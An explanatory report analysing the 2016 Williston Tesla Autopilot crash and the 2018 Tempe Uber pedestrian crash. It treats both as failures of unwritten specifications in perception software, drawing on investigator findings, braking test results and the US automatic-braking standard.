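# What the Williston and Tempe crashes show about unwritten specifications for automated-driving perception

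## What happened in the two crashes, and what is an implicit specification?

The Williston crash killed the driver of a Tesla on a Florida highway in 2016. The Tempe crash killed a woman on foot in Arizona in 2018, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. In both crashes, a computer was steering the car and controlling its speed, and the software did not brake in time. Both can be understood through the idea of an implicit specification, which is a requirement on a system's behaviour that its training data, list of object classes or test cases set without anyone stating it.

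At 4:36 p.m. on May 7, 2016, a 2015 Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A, a divided four-lane road west of Williston, Florida. The driver had switched on two functions of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. One holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, and the other steers within the lane. A truck coming the other way turned left across the eastbound lanes, and the Tesla hit the side of its semitrailer at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the 40-year-old driver, who was alone, died. The afternoon was clear, and according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. Nothing in the car's records shows that its software detected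 the trailer. Autopilot did not slow the car, no collision warning sounded, and the brakes never came on.

The second crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its experimental self-driving system. It was on its second lap of a test route, with one operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) names the victim as Elaine Herzberg. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at about 44 mph, and tracked her until the crash. It never classified her as a pedestrian,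 and it did not predict that her path would cross the car's until 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

Two federal agencies deal with crashes like these. The NTSB investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, which it cannot enforce. It does not assign blame, and the law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, sets safety standards for new vehicles, investigates suspected defects and can seek recalls. NHTSA acted first after Williston, opening an investigation in June 2016 into whether Tesla's emergency braking and Autopilot had functioned as designed. It closed the investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect,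 which left open whether the design was adequate for the road.

### From sensor to brake

A car that does some or all of its own driving has to turn sensor measurements into steering and braking commands. Cameras capture shapes, colours, signs and traffic lights but give distance only indirectly. Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing their return. Lidar does the same with laser pulses, from which software can build a three-dimensional picture of the surfaces around the car. Uber's Volvo had eleven cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres. The Tesla's collision warning and emergency braking used a camera and radar.

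*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) divides the rest of the work into understanding, deciding and acting. In Uber's software, understanding had roughly four steps. The software detected an object by picking it out of the sensor data as a separate thing, tracked it over time to get its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then used the class and the stored past positions to compute where the object would go next, which is called path prediction. The planning software compared that path with the car's own and changed speed or direction if the two met.

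Errors early in this chain carry through to later steps. The planner's only information about the street is a list of objects with their classes and predicted paths. If the software puts a person in the wrong class, it may predict the wrong path for her, and if it leaves a trailer off the list, the car will not brake for it. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a shorter chain of the same sort. It applies the brakes without the driver's input, and only when it computes that a collision is imminent.

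SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and NHTSA has adopted the scale. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, or driver-assistance system. It steered and controlled speed, but the driver had to watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards the system monitors the road, and a system meant to do the whole driving task is called an automated driving system. Uber was still developing a system of this kind. On routes the company had already mapped, it changed lanes, made turns and stopped at lights by itself, and an operator was in the car because the system was being tested. The Uber operator and the Autopilot driver had similar jobs, since both had to watch a system that mostly needed no intervention.

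Each system also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers intend it to work in. Uber allowed its Tempe tests by day and by night on urban and rural roads, but not on highways, above 45 mph, or in heavy rain or snow. This is a kind of written specification, but it covers where and when the car may drive, not what it has to recognise there.

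### Writing down what software must do

In conventional programming, a specification states what a piece of software must do, precisely enough that someone can check the software against it. For example, a routine that sorts whole numbers accepts any finite list of them. Its output must meet two conditions: no number is smaller than the one before it, and the list contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. For the input 3, 1, 2, the only correct output is 1, 2, 3. The two conditions cover every possible list, including those no tester has tried.

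Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give the general form. A specification is a pair of conditions, a precondition *pre* on the input and a postcondition *post* on input and output together. A function F meets it if, for every input I,

I satisfies *pre* ⇒ (I, F(I)) satisfies *post*.

A specification is complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input, as the specification for sorting does. It is partial if it allows more than one output for some legal inputs.

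Salay and Czarnecki try to write the conditions for an F that takes a camera image and answers yes or no to whether it shows a pedestrian. An upright figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is hidden. An object eight feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, which rules out trucks but not mailboxes. They also describe what they call the grounding problem, which is that "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in terms of pixels than "pedestrian". Human categories of this sort seem to need examples as well as rules, so developers train a model on examples instead of programming it from a specification.

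Some of what a car must perceive is easier to specify. Salay and Czarnecki contrast a requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres with one to detect all obstacles within 10 metres. They argue that engineers can specify the obstacle requirement precisely and program it with lidar, radar and signal processing, and that it is sufficient for avoiding collisions because every pedestrian is an obstacle. This is probably too hopeful about obstacles, since a drifting plastic bag also reflects laser light, and a car that brakes hard for every bag endangers the traffic behind it. Still, the contrast matters for both crashes, because a car should avoid hitting a trailer across the road or a woman with a bicycle however it classifies them.

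Without a specification, many of the usual methods for checking software also no longer apply. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, assumes that developers begin with complete safety requirements and verify each later step against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki assessed which of the standard's recommended methods still apply to a component that has no specification, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. The weighted share that still applied was 0.50 for verification methods and 0.52 for testing methods. Even these scores assume that engineers can interpret the component's inner workings, which they mostly cannot do with neural networks.

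Rahimi, Guo and colleagues raised the same problem in a 2019 position paper, *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*. They argue that a learned component takes its behaviour from patterns in the training data, so safety assessors have no stated behaviour to judge it against. They propose first specifying the concept, using a widely accepted benchmark for what "pedestrian" covers, and then checking what is missing from the dataset and the model. The problem was still unsettled in 2025, when Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins surveyed the field in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and warned that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning well.

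### What takes the specification's place

A trained system produces some output for every input, so something must determine what counts as an obstacle, even if no one has specified it. Burton and colleagues describe a semantic gap between what the designers intend and the explicit specification they build from. In their view, machine learning moves this problem without removing it, because developers no longer have to derive a full specification but do have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention. They give the example of a classifier that rates an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, when a human can see no difference between the frames. The gap was still open when *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) illustrated it with automated cars that had got stuck in concrete at a construction site or failed to clear the way for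 emergency vehicles.

An implicit specification fills the gap by default, and it has three sources. One is the training dataset, the collection of labelled images or other recordings from which the model learns. If every pedestrian in the dataset is standing or walking, the dataset works somewhat like a rule that pedestrians stand or walk, although nobody chose that rule. The model may then miss a person in a wheelchair. It may also detect her, since models do generalise beyond their examples, but nobody can tell from the dataset how far. Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute for a specification because it is finite, nothing guarantees that it is representative, and the situations that matter most for safety are often rare. In the Williston case, the relevant images are those used for the EyeQ3, the chip that processed the Tesla's camera feed.

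The object taxonomy, the list of classes a perception system can assign to what it detects, is another carrier of implicit specifications. Uber's list had separate classes for pedestrians and bicyclists. A person walking beside a bicycle has some features of each, and the class names alone don't determine which one applies. At Tempe, the software's label for Herzberg changed between vehicle, other and bicycle. These changes mattered because Uber's path prediction depended on the label.

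Then there are scenario assumptions, the beliefs built into a design about which traffic situations it will meet. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a formula from the requirements researchers Zave and Jackson that shows where such beliefs enter:

D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement, what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification of the machine, and D is the set of assumptions about the machine's surroundings. The formula means that if D holds and the machine satisfies S, then R follows. Let R be that the car does not run into other vehicles, and let S be that it brakes for slow, stopped or decelerating vehicles ahead of it in its own lane. This S is close to how the NTSB described the Tesla's collision warning and braking. R follows only if D includes the assumption that any vehicle in the way was travelling ahead in that lane. When a truck turns across the road, D is false,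 and the car can do everything S requires and still hit the truck.

### Violating a specification and meeting a bad one

If the sorting routine returns 1, 3, 2, it violates its specification, and the programmer has a bug to fix. But suppose the person who wrote the specification forgot the second condition, that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. A routine that always returns an empty list would then meet the specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. No test against the specification will catch this mistake, because it is in the specification itself.

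The car industry's standards now cover mistakes of this second sort. ISO 26262 deals with faults. A separate standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise without a fault and lists "insufficiencies of specification" among their causes. Its first edition appeared four years after the Tempe crash. The standard also covers components that perform too poorly, so it does not divide mistakes exactly as the sorting example does.

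Williston fairly clearly belongs with the empty list. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck", and NHTSA found no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. Tempe is harder to place. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and much of its handling of Herzberg followed from the design. But the system had a class for pedestrians and never assigned her to it. Most people would call that an error even without a document to prove it. Whether it violates a specification depends on whether an unwritten intention counts as one.

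"Implicit specification" is an analyst's term that the investigators did not use. In its Tempe findings, the NTSB used "specifications" to mean the limits of the braking system, which Uber had set in numbers. An emergency was a situation that called for a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The agency described the failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path as "functional limitations". The probable causes it named were human failures: at Williston, a truck driver who did not yield and a car driver who was not paying attention, and at Tempe, an operator who was looking at her phone. Treating the crashes as gaps in an unwritten specification means drawing an inference from the investigators' evidence that they did not draw themselves.

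## Why did the Tesla not treat the crossing trailer as an obstacle?

The Tesla braked automatically only when its camera and radar both detected the same obstacle. The camera's software was trained to recognize vehicles from behind, and the radar was meant to pick out vehicles travelling in the car's own direction. The trailer was side-on and moving across the road, so it met neither condition. The car also had a fallback for objects its camera could not classify, which in principle should have covered the trailer, but it did not trigger, and the surviving records are not enough to establish why.

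### Two sensors that had to agree

The car had one black-and-white camera at the top of the windshield and a Bosch radar behind the front grille. The radar had a range of 525 feet in ideal conditions, according to Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017), a summary of the investigators' technical file. At 74 mph a car covers that distance in 4.8 seconds, so the truck was within radar range for about that long at most. A processing unit from Mobileye, which used the company's EyeQ3 chip, picked objects out of the camera's images, combined them with the radar's measurements and passed the result to the rest of Autopilot.

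The camera's software classified objects to decide whether each was a target, meaning something the car might have to brake for. The radar measured where objects were and how fast the car was closing on them. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the agency's investigation, explains that both served to prevent front-to-rear collisions and that the car braked only if both agreed. In its written answers to the agency, Tesla likewise described a system for vehicles "moving in the same general direction" as the car.

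Direction matters because a radar measures speed only along its own line of sight. For an object straight ahead, the speed at which the gap closes is

v(closing) = v(car) − v(object) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions of travel. If the Tesla is doing 74 mph and a car ahead is doing 60 mph the same way, θ is 0, cos θ is 1, and the gap closes at 14 mph. An overhead sign doesn't move, so the gap closes at 74 mph. For a truck crossing at a right angle, cos θ is 0 and the gap again closes at 74 mph, however fast the truck is going. By this measure the truck looks like a sign or a bridge and unlike ordinary traffic.

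Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false positives (detections of hazards that do not exist) but increases misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that each sensor reports a nonexistent hazard once in 1,000 opportunities and misses 5% of real ones. If their errors are independent, both raise the same false alarm only once in a million opportunities, but the combined system misses almost 10% of real hazards (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). At Williston the errors were probably not independent, because a crossing trailer was an unfamiliar case for both sensors.

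### A dataset of vehicles seen from behind

NHTSA wrote that the camera's EyeQ3 chip classified vehicles using "a large dataset of the rear images of vehicles", and that complex or unusual shapes might delay or prevent classification. The agency presumably meant that Mobileye had trained the software on such images, since a chip like this does not look up pictures while the car is moving.

NHTSA applied this to the crash in footnote 8 of the same report, writing that the side of a tractor trailer "would not be a 'true' target in the EyeQ3 vision system dataset". It added that the radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same longitudinal direction as the Tesla, and the truck was not.

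This is the clearest statement by an investigator, in the official record of either crash, that a dataset limited what a car could recognise. If the targets in the dataset were all rear views, then the camera system's category "vehicle" covered only vehicles seen from behind, whatever drivers or Tesla's engineers meant by the word. That limit is an implicit specification in the sense used here, and it came from the training data.

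The evidence is limited, though. NHTSA did not report how many images there were, or whether Mobileye had left side views out on purpose or just had few of them. The NTSB described the camera's limits without referring to a dataset. Tesla's answers to NHTSA might have supplied these details, but the passages on object recognition and crossing-path collisions are blacked out in the public copy.

It can also be argued that Mobileye openly decided what the product was for and then chose its dataset to match, rather than letting the dataset define the purpose. The company supplied its braking technology for rear-end collisions, and images of the backs of vehicles are the right training material for that. This argument seems right but incomplete, because a purpose such as "prevent rear-end collisions" doesn't specify which views of which vehicles the software must recognise. For example, a truck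 halfway through a turn shows part of its back and part of its side. The training images determine how the software handles such cases, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone wrote down how it should handle them.

Even if Mobileye had trained the camera on thousands of images of trailers seen from the side, the car would still have needed a matching radar detection to treat the trailer as an obstacle.

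### The fallback for unclassified objects

The NTSB explained that, with cruise control on, the Tesla's automatic braking could also respond to an object in its path that the camera could not classify as a vehicle, as long as both the camera and the radar detected it. This comes close to the requirement that Salay and Czarnecki thought engineers could specify, to detect every obstacle regardless of what it is.

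Tesla had added something of this kind only months before the crash. In a statement quoted in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot's automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye's system*, the company said that since January 2016 Autopilot had braked for "any interruption of the ground plane" in the car's path, provided that a consistent radar signal matched it. This is almost certainly the same function. Electrek dates it to version 7.1 of Tesla's software, which the crashed car was running, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), a separate study of the crash site and the wreck. Cruise control was on, and the data showed that automatic braking was enabled. So the fallback was very likely available, and the camera's lack of a class for the side of a trailer should not have mattered.

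The fallback may have failed because the camera never picked the trailer out as an object. The fallback could work without classifying an object but not without detecting it, and detection also depends on what the developers designed the software to pick out.

The Tesla may also have missed the trailer because its body hung above the road. Software that looks for interruptions in the road surface (the "ground plane") may miss things above it. NHTSA's crash investigators measured the bottom edge of the parked trailer at 103 cm above the ground. The Tesla struck the trailer near the middle, about three metres ahead of the rear wheels, where the road continued underneath. Such software could treat the gap as open road even though the car's roof would not fit through it. Tesla named the trailer's height among the reasons its automatic braking had not fired, but it did not explain how the height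 mattered, and no investigator reported testing whether it made the fallback fail.

The truck's motion may also have mattered. NHTSA described the added function as braking for stationary objects in the car's path, and the truck was moving. The same crash investigators calculated that the truck had reached 15 to 18 mph by impact, if the driver's account of stopping in the median is right. The NTSB placed the impact about 45 feet behind the front of the truck. At that speed, a truck travels 45 feet in roughly two seconds, so it had been in the Tesla's lane for only about that long. Two seconds of hard braking on dry asphalt would have slowed the car by about 35 mph, but only if the software had treated the truck as an obstacle immediately.

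### What the car recorded

The NTSB found no record that the car had detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object, although forward collision warning and automatic braking were both enabled. For the last 95 seconds before the crash (98 according to NHTSA's crash investigators), the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead in its lane. The driver's last input was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 111 seconds before the crash.

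These findings depend on Tesla's decoding of the car's data. The car stored most of its records in a format that only Tesla's software could read, so the NTSB chose the variables it considered relevant and Tesla converted them. Tesla supplied 53 variables and 42 kinds of error message, covering 42 hours.

"Did not detect" in the official findings means that the system as a whole never treated the truck as an obstacle, so we can't infer from it what each sensor measured. Electronic Design explains that the car saved detailed radar and camera data as a snapshot when a collision warning or automatic braking occurred. Tesla reported no such event, and no event showing that the system had detected a stationary object in the car's path. Both kinds of event would be absent if neither sensor picked up the trailer, and probably also if the radar picked it up and the software then dismissed the signal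 as harmless.

The camera images might have helped, but the car saved them only when there was a warning or a braking event. It then kept eight frames, one second apart, centred on that event. There was no such event at Williston. Investigators recovered eight images from the car's memory card, but they came from an earlier, unrelated event. What the camera saw in the seconds before the crash and how the software interpreted it are unknown.

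### The explanations of 2016

Tesla published its first explanation on June 30, 2016, more than six months before NHTSA's report. In a blog post that WRAL TechWire reprinted in full, the company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". This explains the camera's failure but not the radar's, because radar does not depend on colour or daylight. The same day, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid braking for no reason (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot death*).

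Mobileye gave a different account a day later. Its spokesman, Dan Galves, said that the industry defined and designed automatic emergency braking to avoid rear-end collisions. He said that current systems were not built to brake for a "laterally crossing vehicle" like the one in this crash, and that Mobileye would add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path in 2018. Tesla replied with the statement about the ground plane. It said that the trailer's high white side and a radar signal "very similar to an overhead sign" had together kept the brakes from activating in this crash.

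The two companies' explanations differ on whether the trailer's colour mattered. If Mobileye was right, it did not, because its system would not have braked for any crossing vehicle. Under Tesla's explanation, its own software could in principle brake for a crossing truck but failed to this time because of an unlucky combination of the truck's appearance and radar signal, so the car might have stopped for a dark trailer on the same road.

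By July 28, Tesla was less certain of its explanation. Its staff briefed aides of the US Senate's commerce committee that day and offered two theories, according to an unnamed source in *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016). Either the camera and the radar had both failed to detect the truck, or the camera had missed it and the computer had judged the radar signal to be false, possibly from an overpass or a sign. Tesla had stated the second theory as fact four weeks earlier. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Searching for Explanation of Tesla Autopilot Crash* (2016) reported that the company would not discuss the briefing, except to deny having suggested that the cameras or radar "caused" the accident.

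The official findings are closer to Mobileye's account than to Tesla's. NHTSA's explanation in footnote 8 refers to the view of the trailer and its direction of travel, and mentions neither white paint nor a bright sky. When the agency tested a similar Model S on a track, the car did not respond effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing its path. The NTSB noted that the sun was high and behind the Tesla, and a witness told its investigators that glare was not a problem. This does not disprove Tesla's point about the camera, because a sunlit white surface can blend into a bright sky without glare, and no image survives to check. But neither agency adopted Tesla's explanation, and the limits they described would have applied to a trailer of any colour.

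Tesla's claim about the radar is better supported. The formula above shows that a crossing truck and an overhead sign have nearly the same closing speed, and NHTSA confirmed that the software's object classification was designed to avoid needless braking. But no one has yet proven that the radar returned a sign-like signal at Williston.

### The cost of braking for nothing

A car that brakes hard on an open highway for a sign can injure its occupants or cause the driver behind to hit it. Its designers therefore have to decide how sure the software must be before it brakes. In simple terms, braking is worthwhile when

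p × L(miss) > (1 − p) × L(false)

where p is the probability that the obstacle is real, L(miss) is the harm done by failing to brake for a real one, and L(false) is the harm done by braking for nothing.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that cars pass under 100,000 signs and bridges for every trailer that gives a similar radar signal. From the radar alone, p is then about 1 in 100,000, and the car should ignore the signal unless missing a trailer is more than 100,000 times as harmful as stopping needlessly. A designer could reasonably choose to ignore the signal. That choice depends on a scenario assumption, an estimate of how often trailers cross in front of cars using the system, and it is the wrong choice whenever a trailer does cross. NHTSA asked Tesla how it filtered out false positives, but the answer is blacked out in the public copy.

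Until Tesla released version 8 of its software in September 2016, the radar only supplemented the camera. *Upgrading Autopilot* (Tesla, 2016) announced that the radar could now serve as a primary sensor, without the camera confirming what it found. The post calls false alarms "the big problem" with this. Metal reflects radar like a mirror, and a discarded soda can with its concave end facing the car can look like a large obstacle. A sign on a rise in the road, or a bridge over a dip, often appears directly in the car's path until it is too late to brake.

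The update dealt with this in three steps. First, the software used six times as many radar objects as before, on the same hardware. It then compared radar snapshots taken every tenth of a second to separate real objects from stray reflections. The last step used data from other Teslas. At first the cars would only record where the radar found signs, bridges and other stationary objects, and compare when they would have braked with what their drivers did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla added its location to a list of things to ignore. Once the data showed that false alarms would be rare, cars would begin to brake gently on the radar signal alone, and brake at full force when the software was about 99.99% certain of a collision. Taken literally, that threshold makes sense only if a needless emergency stop is some 10,000 times worse than a crash, so the figure is probably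 an expression of caution more than an actual setting.

This removed the agreement rule for objects the radar detected with high confidence, so the car could brake for them even if the camera had not recognised them. A trailer across the road at Williston would not have been on the list of harmless objects unless a sign or bridge stood there too. But the list is itself a specification by example, because past drivers' behaviour at a location determines what the car may ignore there. A truck stopped under a listed bridge could be hard to distinguish from the bridge.

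Musk told reporters that the update would probably have prevented the fatal crash. *Tesla says it's improving Autopilot by boosting radar* (Fowler, 2016) quotes him as saying that he had wanted such a change since the previous year but had heard it was technically impossible. Neither agency published a test of his claim about the crash. NHTSA's closing report mentions only "several enhancements" to braking in version 8. A year after the update, the NTSB wrote that driver-assistance systems then on the market still could not reliably identify and respond to crossing traffic.

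## Which crash situations was automatic braking built and tested for?

Carmakers built the automatic braking systems of 2016 to prevent rear-end collisions, and US consumer tests covered only those. The Williston crash was a crossing-path collision, in which another vehicle moves across the car's path. Engineers had run crossing-path tests years before the crash and found that no system could reliably pass them.

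### Crossing tests in the 2011 braking project

In September 2007 the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research group of carmakers, began an NHTSA-sponsored project to develop tests for crash-imminent braking and estimate how much it would reduce injuries. Crash-imminent braking is the part of AEB that brakes when the driver does nothing. The final report, published in September 2011, confirmed that systems using radar, cameras or both could prevent rear-end collisions or make them less severe.

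The project marked its test methods for several other types of crash as "not validated". These included straight crossing path crashes, where a vehicle comes from the side at a junction, and left turn across path crashes, where an oncoming vehicle turns in front of the car, as the truck did at Williston. They also included head-on crashes and crashes into poles or trees. NHTSA quoted the reasons when it closed its Tesla investigation in 2017. The engineers had written and tried out procedures for these crashes, but the systems did not respond reliably under any configuration or setting. A crossing vehicle was in view so briefly that the software recognised it very late or not at all. The events leading up to such a crash were also hard to predict, and a system that braked for crossing vehicles might brake unnecessarily more often. The engineers did not expect carmakers to offer such braking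 soon, and thought other safety technologies might suit these crashes better.

The problem of time in view comes from geometry. Suppose a car and another vehicle approach the same point at right angles, each at a constant speed, and will collide there in t seconds. The car is then v(car) × t away from that point, and the other vehicle is v(other) × t away. Seen from the car, the other vehicle is at an angle β from straight ahead, where

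tan β = v(other) / v(car)

The time t cancels out, so the angle stays the same until the collision. If both vehicles are travelling at 15 mph, β is 45°, and a sensor with a narrower view than that detects the other vehicle only at the last moment, if at all. If the car is travelling at 35 mph instead, β falls to 23°.

At Williston, the Tesla was traveling at 74 mph and the truck probably at 15 to 18 mph, so the angle β was only about 11° to 14°. This put the trailer almost straight ahead, where a forward camera and radar both point. Lack of time in view therefore probably explains less about Williston than about a crash at a slow city junction. The other two reasons apply in both cases, since a truck that has begun to turn may stop halfway, clear the lane in time or block it.

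### Three rear-end cases

NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) tests new cars so that buyers can compare them. Since model year 2010 it has tested forward collision warnings with the car ahead stopped, moving more slowly, or braking. The braking project also validated these three situations. In November 2015 the agency announced that it would add automatic braking to the program from model year 2018.

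In March 2016, two months before the Williston crash, 20 manufacturers with 99% of the US market promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that they would make AEB standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans three years later. IIHS, a research body that insurers fund, predicted that AEB would cut rear-end crashes by 40% and made no prediction about other kinds of crashes.

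It was reasonable to start with rear-end crashes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, its 2024 braking rule, reports that US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, and that 1,798 people died in them. But a car could do well in all three tests even if it couldn't respond to a vehicle coming from the side.

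### A Tesla and a Mercedes on the test track

After the crash, NHTSA checked what such cars did when something crossed in front of them. *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300* (Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of a 2015 model of each car at a proving ground in Ohio between July and September 2016. The Mercedes had a stereo camera and three radars, more sensors than the Tesla had. In the crossing tests, the Tesla ran version 7.1 of its software, as did the car that crashed.

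In most of the rear-end tests, the target was a light, rigid shell modelled on a Ford Fiesta. In the crossing tests, it was a foam car about the size of a Smart ForTwo, with materials that gave it a realistic radar signal. The foam car rode on a robotic platform about four inches high, which the test car could drive over.

The team tested each car with cruise control off, with adaptive cruise control on, and with both cruise control and automatic steering on. In the rear-end tests, the cars drove at 15 to 45 mph, and the team ran each combination of speeds and settings three times. In the crossing tests, the cars drove at 15 to 35 mph and the target at 15 or 25 mph, and the team ran each combination once with each of two timings. With one timing, the vehicles collided unless the car braked, and with the other, they missed each other by about 1.6 feet.

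The table adds up the results for all speeds and settings. Its last two rows include only runs the team had timed to end in a collision.

| What the other vehicle did | Tesla: collisions avoided | Mercedes: collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Stood still ahead | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Drove more slowly ahead | 33 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Braked ahead | 14 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Turned left across the car's path | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
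| Crossed from the side | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 |

With cruise control on, the Tesla avoided 47 of 48 rear-end collisions and the Mercedes avoided all 48. In the crossing runs, neither car braked and the Tesla gave no warning. The Mercedes warned its driver in four runs, all with the target coming from the side. One warning, at 25 mph, came 23 milliseconds before impact. The other three, at 35 mph, came 0.74 to 0.87 seconds before, which is less time than most drivers need to react. It gave no warnings at 15 mph. We would expect more warnings at higher speeds from the geometry, because β shrinks as the car goes faster, but there were too few runs to confirm this pattern.

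The tests used much lower speeds than those in the Williston crash and a small foam car as the target, and each combination was run only once, which gives little indication of how often a system would fail. They are still relevant to Tesla's suggestion that the trailer's height played a part. The height may have made detection harder, but the Tesla also failed to brake for the crossing foam car, whose body came down almost to the road. The fallback for objects the camera could not classify should have been available in the runs with cruise control on, but it did not stop the car.

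The Tesla also had trouble with some rear-end cases. With cruise control off, it avoided 21 of 30 collisions, while the Mercedes avoided 27. When the Tesla was driven at 25 mph toward a car moving at 10 mph, it hit the target in all three runs, at relative speeds of 2.3 to 5.6 mph. NHTSA's consumer test for this case requires a car to avoid the collision in at least five of seven runs, so a car that hit the target three times would fail.

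In another series, both vehicles were traveling at 25 mph when the one in front braked. The Tesla hit the target at 4.9, 15.9 and 20.0 mph, and its automatic braking never came on in the two faster impacts. Forkenbrock and colleagues noticed in their video that the target cast a shadow to one side in those two runs but not in the other. In an extra fourth run without a shadow, the car braked and hit the target at 4.4 mph. They did not establish a cause, and in a later series at 35 mph the cruise control slowed the car normally in two of three runs despite a shadow. If shadows did matter, the system depended on a condition that the three-case test program did not mention, even in the kind of crash the system was built for.

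### Why NHTSA found no defect

NHTSA also asked a dozen manufacturers and several major suppliers whether AEB had become able to handle crossing-path collisions since 2011. None of them said that their systems through model year 2016 were designed to brake in such a crash.

NHTSA closed its Tesla investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reasoned that the automatic braking system was meant to prevent rear-end collisions, that the system matched the state of the art, and that braking for a crossing truck was outside its expected capabilities. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

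On this reasoning, the braking system was acceptable because it did what it was designed to do, and the evidence for that design purpose came largely from what the industry built and tested. NHTSA cited no written requirement that addressed crossing vehicles. In effect, the three rear-end tests had become the specification. The Tesla had done badly in one of them, but the defence of the system required only that the crash be of a kind the tests left out.

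There is a good argument for NHTSA's conclusion. No braking system prevents every crash, and if failing to brake for a crossing truck were a defect, every manufacturer in the survey would have had to recall its cars. A new standard for all carmakers seems a better remedy than recalls for an industry-wide gap. The agency also looked beyond whether the system worked as designed. It noted that under US case law, an unreasonable risk from foreseeable misuse can be a defect, and it examined driver distraction separately.

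Mercedes disclosed the gap more clearly than Tesla did. Forkenbrock and colleagues noted that the Mercedes manual said the car's automatic braking did not react to oncoming or crossing traffic. Tesla's manual said its system worked when a "frontal collision" was likely, without saying whether that included crossing vehicles. It listed a few situations in which the car might not detect a vehicle and warned that the list was not exhaustive, so an owner would have had to infer that crossing vehicles were excluded.

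### What the US braking rule covers

Congress ordered an automatic braking standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. The agency estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. It applies to new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds, and most manufacturers must comply by September 1, 2029.

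In the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* defines AEB broadly, to cover imminent collisions with any "vehicles, objects, and road users" in or near the car's path. A trailer across the road and a woman with a bicycle both fit that definition. The requirements are narrower, covering only braking for a "lead vehicle" at about 6 to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at about 6 to 45 mph. In the tests, the car must not touch the target. With a vehicle ahead, it must avoid contact at up to 50 mph without the driver's help, and at up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly.

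FMVSS 127 defines the lead vehicle, which the car must avoid hitting, as a "vehicle test device" that is ahead of the car in the same lane and faces the same way, so the standard literally substitutes a test for a specification. The three test situations are still a stopped, a slower and a braking lead vehicle. A car that never brakes for a crossing trailer can therefore comply with the standard.

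The standard's test conditions also exclude signs, bridges and gantries above the car's path, which make trailers hard to recognise. A manufacturer therefore does not have to show that its software can tell a sign from a trailer. One test checks for needless braking by having the car drive over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. The car fails if it brakes harder than the driver by 0.25 g or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

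The standard is more relevant to Tempe. According to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a guide from a supplier of test equipment, the pedestrian tests include an adult or child crossing from either side and a pedestrian standing in the car's path. Manufacturers must pass pedestrian tests in both daylight and darkness. When Uber's software detected Herzberg, the Volvo was going about 44 mph, just within the standard's speed range for pedestrian braking. But the standard applies to cars as manufactured, and Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

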